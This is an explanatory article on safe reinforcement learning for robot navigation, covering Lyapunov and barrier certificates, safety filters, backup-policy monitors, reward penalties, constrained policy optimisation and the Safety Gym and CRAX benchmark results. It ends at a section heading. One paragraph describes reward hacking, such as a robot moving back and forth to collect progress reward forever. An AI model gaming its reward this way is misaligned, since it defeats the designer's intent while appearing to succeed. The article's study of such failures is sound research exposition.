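# Safe reinforcement learning for robot navigation with learned Lyapunov functions and runtime monitors

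## Reinforcement learning, Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and monitors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The learning program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to make wheeled, legged and humanoid robots move through cluttered spaces, often without writing down the robot's equations of motion. However, it does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. A controller may avoid every obstacle in a million simulated steps and hit one in the next, and training does not identify the situations in which this will happen.

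Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, has long used certificates. These are functions of a system's state whose properties, if they hold everywhere required, prove that the system is stable or safe. Work on safe robot navigation combines certificates with reinforcement learning. The robot runs a learned policy accompanied by a certificate, which is often a second neural network. During operation, a runtime monitor checks the robot's state or proposed action and intervenes when a safety test fails. Lyapunov functions are certificates for reaching a goal, and barrier functions are certificates for staying out of hazards, the regions the robot must not enter.

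### Training a policy from reward

The state s is a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and the action a is the command it sends to its motors. At time step t the robot observes s_t, applies a_t, arrives in a new state s_{t+1} and receives a reward R_t. The designer chooses the reward; for navigation it might be the distance by which the last step brought the robot closer to its goal. The policy π is a function, here a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. Training looks for a policy with a large discounted return,

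R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + γ³R_3 + …

where the discount factor γ usually lies a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for 37% of its face value, so the robot gains by arriving soon.

The return depends on steps the robot has not yet taken, so the algorithm has to estimate it. The Q function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If there were only a few possible actions, the algorithm could compare their Q values and choose the action with the largest. But a robot's action is usually a set of continuous quantities, such as motor torques, so the algorithm cannot try every action. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) therefore trains two networks together, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that is the policy. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot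 Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) builds its method on DDPG.

In each round of training, the robot moves under the current actor, with some random variation so that it also tries actions the actor would not choose, and the program stores every transition (state, action, reward and next state). The program then draws a batch of stored transitions and adjusts the critic so that Q(s_t, a_t) comes closer to the target R_t + γQ(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of all later rewards. Finally, it adjusts the actor to raise Q(s, π(s)). The program uses slowly changing copies of the networks to compute Q and π in the target, because otherwise the target would shift with every critic update and training could become unstable.

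A navigation policy needs to reach more than one fixed point, so Xiong and colleagues use a state that contains the vector from the robot's position to the goal, together with quantities that do not depend on the robot's position. A robot at (1, 2) with its goal at (4, 6) receives the vector (3, 4), and so does a robot at (11, 12) with its goal at (14, 16). The network treats the two as the same problem, so one policy works for every goal. A safety monitor can therefore redirect the robot by moving the goal, without retraining the policy.

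### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. One can prove that it will come to rest without computing its path, just from the fact that its energy keeps falling. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this argument in the 1890s, and a Lyapunov function V plays the part of the energy. For a robot under a fixed policy, with s_o the state in which it rests at the goal, Xiong and colleagues use three conditions:

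- V(s_o) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 at every other state;
- V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) < 0 at every step before the robot arrives.

For example, a robot might move along a line with its goal at p = 0, under a policy that multiplies its position p by 0.8 at each step. If V = p², the first two conditions hold. After one step V is (0.8p)² = 0.64p², a fall of 36%, so the third holds too. A robot that starts at p = 0.5 moves to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, while V falls from 0.25 to 0.16, 0.10 and 0.066.

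The states in which V is below some constant C form a level set (strictly, a sublevel set). If the robot is in this set at time t, then V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t) < C, so it is still in the set at time t + 1 and, by repetition, at every later time. With C = 0.25, the set is the interval |p| < 0.5, and a robot inside it stays inside while closing in on the goal. The set is therefore a region of attraction, meaning a set of states around the goal that the robot does not leave and from which it reaches the goal.

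V has to fall throughout the level set. If the policy behaved as described only for |p| < 1, the largest usable constant would be C = 1. V could also fall at every step without approaching zero, as in the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which stays above 0.5. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) therefore gives a stronger discrete condition, in which V drops by at least an amount that depends on the distance to the desired state. The example meets this condition, with a drop of 0.36p². A Lyapunov function is also specific to a policy. If the factor 0.8 were replaced by 1.1, the same V would rise by 21% a step, so it would not be a Lyapunov function for the new policy.

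V also contains no information about hazards. Suppose there is a hole in the floor between p = 0.30 and p = 0.35. The robot that starts at p = 0.5 satisfies every Lyapunov condition but falls in on its second step, at p = 0.32. A region of attraction can be treated as safe only after someone has checked that it contains no hazards.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h starts from the hazards instead. It is negative at every hazardous state and non-negative on a chosen set of safe states. If h cannot become negative along the robot's path, the robot never leaves that set. In discrete time the usual sufficient condition is

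h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives the rule in the equivalent form h(next) − h(now) ≥ −αh(now). With α = 0.1, a robot at h = 1 can go no lower than 0.9 on the next step, then 0.81, and so on, so it can get arbitrarily close to the boundary but cannot cross it. With α = 1, the rule requires only that the next value be non-negative, so the robot can reach the edge of the safe set in a single step. The rule also makes a robot that has been pushed out of the safe set move back toward it, since at h = −1 and α = 0.1 the next value must be at least −0.9.

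The continuous-time version replaces the step with a rate of change, requiring dh/dt ≥ −κh, where the gain κ is positive. Mitio Nagumo's original theorem of this kind, proved in 1942, requires only that h not be decreasing at the boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a constraint applied only at the boundary is impractical for a controller because the boundary has no thickness. The term κh extends the constraint to the whole safe set and makes it stricter near the boundary.

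For a fixed policy, the rule is a test that the policy passes or fails. A control barrier function instead requires that, at every safe state, some permitted action keeps the robot in the safe set. It leaves open which of those actions the robot takes, and a monitor needs that freedom to work with a policy that keeps changing. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes constructing a valid control barrier function as a well-known difficulty, and Lyapunov functions are similarly hard to find. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate h or V, and must then separately check the conditions at states that training never sampled.

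Of the two certificates, only a Lyapunov function proves progress toward the goal. A parked robot satisfies the barrier condition forever, because h does not change, but it never reaches its goal. A barrier function does, however, allow detours that a Lyapunov function may forbid. A robot that has to back away from its goal to get around a crate violates the Lyapunov condition for any V that measures straight-line distance, but a barrier function allows the move. A barrier function's safe set can also take whatever shape the hazards leave and need not be centred on a goal.

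Setting h = C − V turns a Lyapunov function V into a barrier function h, provided the level set contains no hazard. In the example, h = 0.25 − p² never decreases. The reverse conversion is not always possible because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, stability is the stronger property. A system that starts in a region that is stable under its controller never leaves it, but a region the system never leaves need not be stable. The safe set obtained from a Lyapunov function is usually smaller than it could be. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the safe positions and speeds form a square, and the Lyapunov level set is an ellipse inside it that leaves out the corners.

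### A robot approaching a wall

Distance to the obstacle is the obvious choice for h, and it works if the robot can set its velocity directly. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates such a case. An object heads for a target behind a wall and must stop at a line 3 metres from that target. Its ordinary controller sets an approach speed of half the remaining distance x to the target, and the barrier rule, with h = x − 3 and a gain of 3 per second, caps the speed at 3(x − 3). At x = 10 the controller sets a speed of 5 metres per second and the cap is 21, so the barrier rule changes nothing. The two speeds are equal at x = 3.6, and from there the cap slows the object smoothly so that it doesn't cross the line.

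Real robots apply forces, so their commands set acceleration, not velocity. The rate of change of distance is then the current speed, which no command can alter at that instant, so a barrier rule based on distance can't guide the controller's choice of command. Distance also doesn't account for momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

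Their simplest worked example, with the origin shifted and the scale halved, shows how a better h comes about. A robot moves along a line toward a wall at p = 1. It has position p and velocity v, and its acceleration a must lie between −1 and +1. Under full braking a robot with forward speed v covers a further v²/2 before it stops. It can avoid the wall exactly when that stopping distance fits into the distance left, so for v > 0 let

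h = 1 − p − v²/2.

If the robot is standing still or moving away from the wall, h is 1 − p. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, the stopping distance and the distance left are both 0.5, so h = 0. Full braking stops the robot exactly at the wall, and anything gentler ends in a collision. At p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, the stopping distance is 0.72 and h = −0.22. The robot is still half a unit from the wall, but even full braking cannot prevent a collision, and it hits the wall 0.54 time units later at a speed of 0.66.

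Moon and colleagues repair the distance barrier differently, by limiting the approach speed to a multiple of the remaining distance. With a multiple of 1, the limit is v ≤ 1 − p. At p = 0.5 this permits a speed of 0.5, half of what the braking formula allows. Unlike the braking formula, this limit can also require more braking than the robot can produce. To stay within the limit when moving at it, the robot must decelerate at a rate equal to the remaining distance, which exceeds its maximum deceleration whenever the wall is more than one unit away. Moon and colleagues omit acceleration limits from their example for simplicity, but on an actual robot these limits determine which states are safe, so a barrier that ignores them may require actions the motors cannot deliver.

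The braking example has a formula because the best emergency manoeuvre is obvious. In general one has to search over manoeuvres, and the safety value expresses the result of that search. Let ℓ(s) be the harm in state s, positive when safety is violated. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define the worst harm along the path of a policy, and then its minimum over policies. In one formula:

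Z*(s) = min over policies π of [ max over k ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_k) ], starting from s_0 = s.

Without the minimum, the expression in brackets is the safety value Z^π(s) of a given policy. A state is feasible if Z*(s) ≤ 0, that is, if some sequence of permitted actions avoids harm forever.

Let harm be p − 1, the robot's distance past the wall, and suppose p = 0.5 and v = 0.8. A policy that brakes at half strength would stop the robot at p = 1.14, so its safety value is +0.14 and the robot collides. Full braking would stop it at p = 0.82, so the best possible safety value, Z*, is −0.18. The state is therefore feasible, and the collision is due to the policy. In this example Z* is exactly −h, so −Z* is a control barrier function with the largest possible safe set.

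A safety value is the maximum harm along a path, whereas a return is a sum. For a path with harms −2, −1, +0.5 and −1, the sum is −3.5, which looks excellent even though the +0.5 is a collision. The maximum is +0.5, so the collision is still visible. Both quantities can be learned step by step. The worst harm from now on is the larger of the harm now and the worst harm from the next state on, and Zhang and colleagues use this relation to train a safety critic much as DDPG trains its critic for reward.

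### The safety filter

A safety filter is a runtime monitor that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that passes the safety test. It projects the policy's proposed action a_prop onto the set of actions that pass, returning the action a in that set that minimises ‖a − a_prop‖². If a_prop itself passes, the filter returns it unchanged.

For the robot at the wall, the rate of change of h is −v − va, or −v(1 + a). The barrier rule dh/dt ≥ −κh then becomes a cap on acceleration:

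a ≤ κh/v − 1.

At p = 0 and v = 1, h is 0.5. With gain κ = 1, the cap on acceleration is −0.5. If the policy proposes an acceleration of +0.3, the filter changes it to −0.5, but it would leave a proposal of −0.7 unchanged. The following table shows the filter's output for a proposal of +0.3 in other states.

| Position p | Speed v | h | Cap on acceleration | Action the robot executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
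| −3 | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | +0.75 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.22 | −1.18 | none passes |

Full braking passes the test in every state with h ≥ 0, since a = −1 makes the rate of change of h zero. So h is a control barrier function here, and the filter always finds an action from a safe start. In the last row it finds none. Zhang and colleagues stress that the projection is then undefined and does not identify the least harmful action, which for this robot would be to brake.

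A digital controller acts in steps, so one can check the result against the discrete rule. If the robot starts at p = 0 and v = 1 and applies an input of −0.5 for 0.1 time units, h falls from 0.5 to 0.451, just above the 0.45 that the rule requires for α = 0.1. With the original input of +0.3, h would have fallen to 0.368.

After a step at +0.3, the robot could still have braked in time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it always returns a safe action and never alters a proposal that would leave the robot inside the largest safe set. By that standard, the filter with gain 1 interferes too early. With gain 3, the cap at p = 0 and v = 1 would be +0.5, so the filter would allow the proposal. A higher gain gives the policy more freedom but delays the correction, which then has to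 be harsher. How much margin to keep depends on how far one trusts the model of the robot, and the formula for h does not determine it.

When acceleration enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, the projection is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. If the test is a neural network that takes the action as an input, the projection is generally not a quadratic program, so the filter has to search for an action that passes or use another trained network that outputs the correction directly.

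### Three ways for a monitor to act

Three kinds of intervention occur in robot navigation: correcting the action, choosing a nearer target, and handing over to another policy.

Xiong and colleagues use the nearer target. Their monitor changes the goal that the policy receives, but not the policy's motor commands, so that a region of attraction around the new goal contains the robot and no hazard. If the shrinking robot from the Lyapunov example is at p = 0, with a wall at p = 1 and a target at p = 0.8, the Lyapunov function guarantees only that the robot's distance to the target never grows. The smallest region that contains the robot therefore reaches from 0 to 1.6 and includes the wall. If the monitor moves the target to 0.4, the region ends at 0.8, clear of the wall. After the robot advances, the monitor can choose a new target. This robot would never have overshot its original target,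 so the caution was unnecessary, but V = p² alone cannot rule out an overshoot.

A monitor that hands over control has a backup policy whose only task is to reach safety. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from aviation, with a human in place of the learned policy. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Their robotic version predicts the next state under the proposed action and lets the action through if the backup policy could still rescue the system from that state. Otherwise, the backup takes control. If the robot at p = 0 and v = 1 carries out a proposed action of +0.3 for 0.1 time units, full braking can still stop it at 0.63. The monitor therefore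 allows the action, whereas the filter with gain 1 cut it to −0.5.

This check needs only a simulation of the backup policy and some states known to be safe, such as standing still, rather than a formula for the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs built on a backup policy, called backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. The weakness of a plain switch is that it acts abruptly. If the robot starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall and its policy always commands full acceleration, an ideal switch does nothing until the halfway point, where the robot's speed is 1.32, and then applies full braking. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a switch can move rapidly back and forth between the two controllers and wear out the motors. In their simulations of this case, the projection acted more gradually and kept slightly more distance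 from the wall.

The designer also has to decide whether the original policy gets control back as soon as the danger condition clears or only after the backup has finished its manoeuvre. Waiting prevents rapid switching between the policy and the backup but interrupts the task for longer.

Some systems combine the methods. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to find the closest action that its safety critic accepts, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The fallback is needed even in states where a safe action exists, because a search of fixed length can miss it.

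## Penalties in the reward and limits on expected cost

A monitor corrects the robot while it moves. The designer can also address safety earlier, during training, by penalising hazards in the reward or limiting expected cost. Both methods are easier to set up than a certificate because they need only a signal indicating when the robot is in a hazard, but they provide much weaker guarantees.

### A price for each step in a hazard

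The simplest method subtracts a constant C from the reward for every step the robot spends in a hazard, but C is hard to choose. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from its goal, and its reward for each step is the number of metres it moves closer. The straight route takes 100 steps, of which steps 46 to 55 lie in a hazard. A detour around the hazard takes 140 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steady progress, the straight route returns 3.17 before penalties and the detour 2.70, because the robot covers the same 5 metres more slowly on the detour. The penalties for the ten hazard steps have a discounted total of 6.08C. The detour therefore has the higher return only if 6.08C exceeds the difference of 0.47, so C must be greater than about 0.08.

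A very large C can make standing still better than moving while the robot is still learning the detour. Early in training, the robot might follow a policy that makes as much progress as the straight route but spends 30 discounted steps, nearly half its time, in hazards. That policy's return is 3.17 − 30C, which falls below the return of 0 for standing still once C exceeds about 0.11.

| Penalty C | Straight route | Detour | Clumsy early policy | Standing still |
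|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2.26 | 2.70 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.70 | −11.83 | 0 |

The detour is still the best policy at C = 0.5. But training changes the policy in small steps, and from the clumsy policy almost any change that makes the robot move less raises the return, so training can settle on standing still before it finds the detour. The usable range of C also depends on the layout. If the detour took 200 steps, C would have to exceed 0.17, and standing still would already earn a higher return than the clumsy policy.

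*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) reports both failures in one experiment. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but incurred massive costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

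Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) use such results to argue against penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue first that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty, so the designer finds out whether C was right only after training. They argue second that even a C that makes the best policy safe does nothing to keep the robot safe while it is learning. The second argument matters less when all training happens in a simulator, as in most of the experiments below.

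People sometimes call such failures "reward hacking", a term that usually means earning high reward in a way the designer did not foresee. For example, a robot rewarded for every step toward the goal but not penalized for steps away could collect reward forever by moving back and forth. The robot that crosses the hazard at C = 0.05 incurs the penalty the designer set, so the mistake is in the size of the penalty rather than in an unforeseen loophole. The robot that stands still fits the term even less well, because it earns 0 when 2.70 is available, which is a failure of training.

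Loopholes can remain when safety is moved out of the reward and into a constraint. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a badly written cost function can be as harmful as a badly written reward. One of their test tasks includes a fragile vase but assigns no cost to hitting it, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still break the vase. They reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from human feedback, and that a rule such as not striking people carries over from one task to the next. They conjecture that this approach has advantages but do not test it experimentally.

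### Shaping the reward

Some terms added to the reward impose no net penalty for entering a hazard. In potential-based shaping, the designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each reward. If Φ is −1 inside a hazard and 0 outside, and γ = 0.99, the robot loses 0.99 when it enters, gains 0.01 for each further step inside, and gains 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero, however long the robot stays in the hazard.

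This happens for any Φ, because each term cancels part of the next and leaves only −Φ(s_0), which the policy cannot change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Achiam and colleagues rederive the result in their appendix. Shaping can speed up learning by giving the robot earlier feedback, but if the best policy under the original reward crosses the hazard, it remains the best policy after shaping.

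The progress reward in the example looks like potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, but it lacks the factor γ. With that factor, the straight route, the detour and standing still would all have a return of exactly 5, and only another reward, such as a bonus for arriving, could make their returns differ.

Designers can also shape the reward with a barrier function, and Kushwaha and Biron list reward and cost shaping among the roles that certificates play in reinforcement learning. A natural version charges the robot for the amount by which it breaks the barrier rule:

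penalty = w · max(0, (1 − α)h(s_t) − h(s_{t+1})), where w is a positive weight.

In the earlier example, the robot at p = 0 approaches the wall at p = 1 with speed 1. An acceleration of +0.3 for 0.1 time units leaves h 0.082 below what the rule requires for α = 0.1, so the penalty is 0.082w. Braking at −0.5 satisfies the rule and incurs no penalty. The robot receives this penalty while it is still almost a full unit from the wall, whereas it would receive a collision penalty only on impact.

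Without the cut-off at zero, the designer would add w[h(s_{t+1}) − (1 − α)h(s_t)] to the reward at every step. For γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these terms equals a constant plus about 0.11w·h(s_t) for each step, so the robot would earn reward for staying far from obstacles even when it was in no danger. With the cut-off, a robot that obeys the rule receives no penalty. But a policy will still break the rule if doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. The penalty also requires a valid h, which the plain hazard penalty does not.

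### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward. Alongside the reward R_t, each step has a cost c_t, for instance 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The designer sets a limit d, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected return and J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. The designer can choose d before training, in units that mean something, such as hazard steps per episode. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which lower cost brings no useful gain, and d marks that point.

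However, the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose d is 25 and a robot runs 100 episodes. If it incurs no cost in 95 of them and a cost of 500 in each of the other five, its average is 25 and it meets the limit. A robot that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode also meets the limit. The two robots may be equally acceptable if the cost measures scratches on a wall, but not if it measures contact with people.

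When the limit is above zero, the robot can also gain reward by using all the cost it is allowed. In the two-route example, suppose the limit d is 3 discounted hazard steps. Crossing the hazard uses 6.08 and earns more reward than the detour. If these are the only routes, the best policy under the limit chooses between them at random and crosses the hazard in 49% of episodes. Discounting weakens the limit further, because at γ = 0.99 a collision 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of a collision now. Many experiments avoid this by summing costs over an episode without a discount.

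Other limits restrict rare disasters more tightly. Ray and colleagues mention a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, and a cap on the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. The robot with five bad episodes has an average cost of 500 over its worst 5%, so it would violate a cap of 25 on that average. Nearly all the methods below limit the average cost over all episodes.

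### Finding the penalty during training

The Lagrange multiplier method turns the constrained problem back into a penalty problem and learns the penalty. It looks for a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that solve

max over π, min over λ of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ this is the penalty method with C = λ. After each round of training the program measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

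λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a learning rate η of 0.01, λ rises by 0.35. It keeps rising until the cost drops below 25 and then starts to fall, so the designer no longer has to guess C.

The multiplier reacts only to violations that have already happened. In one of Achiam and colleagues' training runs, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost jumped. λ took time to rise in response. Starting with a high multiplier is not a good remedy. When they started it at 1,000 for a simpler robot, the robot kept to its limit but could lose much of its reward.

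Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method they propose instead, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is the return expected after action a minus the return expected from the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the next policy by solving

maximise E[A(s, a)]
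subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The states in these averages come from runs of the current policy, and the actions come from the candidate policy π. The left side of the cost constraint is therefore a prediction of π's cost, made without running π. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such predictions match the true quantities in value and slope at the current policy but become less accurate farther from it. The last line therefore keeps π within distance δ of the current policy, in a region called the trust region. The distance D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies differ in the actions they choose.

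Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too long. CPO replaces the first two lines with linear functions of the network's weights and the third with a quadratic one, which gives a small problem it can solve quickly. It then shortens the step until the predicted cost is within the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces cost.

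Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, taken without its sign. For typical settings the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an overshoot of 140. But a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. A stricter version of the update provably never exceeds the limit, but Achiam and colleagues set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical.

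The evidence for CPO is therefore mainly experimental. In the 2017 tests on a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and held it there, while the multiplier method overshot and undershot the limit.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Two years later, tests on a harder set of tasks reversed this ranking. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). The suite simulates three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has one version without hazards and two with increasing numbers of them, which makes 18 tasks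 with constraints and 9 without.

The robots must avoid marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a path. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact.

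They tested two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which both restrict how far one update can move the policy. They tested one version of each that ignored cost and one with a Lagrange multiplier, and they used CPO as the fifth method. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks as fractions of the result for plain PPO. Excess cost is how far the cost exceeded the limit at the end of training, and the last column covers all costs during training.

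| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, while the multiplier methods came close to meeting it but lost most of their return. Ray and colleagues, who include CPO's first author, acknowledge that CPO's failure contradicts the 2017 paper and attribute it to approximation errors on harder tasks. The 2017 version of CPO also penalized the robot for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and the 2019 tests left this penalty out. But CPO had come close to its limit in 2017 even without the penalty, so the omission probably does not explain an excess this large.

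On the walking robot, PPO with a multiplier earned no return on average, and TRPO with a multiplier earned about 5% of what plain PPO earned. The robot could learn to walk and the simpler robots could learn to avoid hazards, but the constrained methods could hardly learn both together. Ray and colleagues also point out that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

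Safety Gym became the model for later test suites. *GUARD* (2023) builds on it, and Jiaming Ji and colleagues published an expanded version, Safety-Gymnasium, in the same year. It is still in use. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs eight of its tasks and compares its method with CPO, among others. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten constrained methods on the harder tasks and reports the probability of safety as well as the reward. A method needs a safety probability of only 50% to count as best on reward in that comparison, which suggests that the field is still far from dependable avoidance.

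The broadest recent comparison is *CRAX*, in which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this kind of test to run entirely on a graphics processor. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They trained plain PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, ten times each, and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes stayed below 25. In the table, a win is the highest reward among the safe methods in one of the 24 combinations of task and level.

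| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Combinations in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Learns a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Learns a multiplier that adjusts faster | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy its remaining cost allowance | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 8 | 71% |
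| FOCOPS | Restricts each update, as CPO does | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

The fixed penalty was safe on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, but this fell to 38% and then 25% as the hazards became harder. The worked example gives reason to expect this drop, since the right penalty changes with the layout. The learned multiplier was safe on every task at the two harder levels, but its rewards were low. P3O and FOCOPS earned the most reward within the limit but broke it on 29% and 17% of combinations, so no method was best on both reward and safety.

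The trade-off between safety and task performance need not be severe. In one example episode of a goal-reaching task, plain PPO drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31.

The rankings are sensitive to tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened a general PPO setting unrelated to safety, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on the box-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the multiplier's low reward. The scores are also less certain with fewer training runs. With three runs per task, the number Ray and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval reached about 40% of the average score on either side, compared with 22% with five runs.

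All these results come from robots that receive clean measurements of their own motion and of nearby objects. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the policies camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. Even plain PPO, which ignores the cost limit, failed on those five, so images made the tasks hard to learn even without a safety constraint. On the other three, every method collected less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

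### A Lyapunov function for cumulative cost

CPO and the multiplier method both handle the limit as one number for a whole run. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, break it down into a separate condition for each state. They start from a baseline policy π_B that already meets the limit, such as one that simply minimises cost. They then look for a non-negative function L of the state with two properties:

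- c(s) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(s) at every state s, when the robot follows π_B;
- L(s_0) ≤ d at the starting state s_0.

One can read L(s) as the cost allowance that remains in state s. The cost of the current step plus the expected allowance at the next must not exceed it. Now let any other policy satisfy the first condition at every state. Applying the condition repeatedly gives

L(s_0) ≥ c(s_0) + E[L(s_1)] ≥ c(s_0) + E[c(s_1)] + E[L(s_2)] ≥ …

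and so on, until the right side contains the whole expected cost of the run. Since L(s_0) is at most d, the new policy meets the limit.

The baseline's own expected future cost satisfies both conditions, but it leaves the new policy little room to take risks in exchange for reward. Chow and colleagues therefore add a small extra cost e to every step and define L(s) as the expected sum of c + e from s onward under the baseline. They make e as large as the limit allows. If the limit is 25 and the baseline has an expected cost of 5 over episodes of 100 steps, the unused 20 spreads out to e = 0.2 per step. The condition on a new policy π then becomes

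E_π[L(next state)] − E_{π_B}[L(next state)] ≤ e.

Suppose the baseline's action leads to a state with L = 24 and a quicker but riskier action leads to one with L = 26. If π takes the risky action with probability q, the expected value of L rises by 2q, so q can be at most 0.1. Because the condition is linear in the action probabilities, the best permitted probabilities for each state can be found with a small linear program when there are only a few possible actions.

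The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the procedure repeats with a new L. Chow and colleagues prove that, if the calculations are exact, every policy in the sequence meets the limit and none performs worse than the one before. Their guarantee that the permitted policies include the best one holds only if the baseline is already close to that policy, which is hard to check in practice.

The tests used a 25-by-25 grid, where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination while crossing few obstacles and occasionally slipped in a random direction. When the map and slip probabilities were known, the Lyapunov method always found a policy that met the limit and performed well. The multiplier method came close to the best return in most settings but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. When the vehicle had to learn by trial and error, the Lyapunov versions started from a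 random policy, so the guarantee did not apply at first. Once they found a safe policy, all their later policies were also safe.

### Two projections and an office robot

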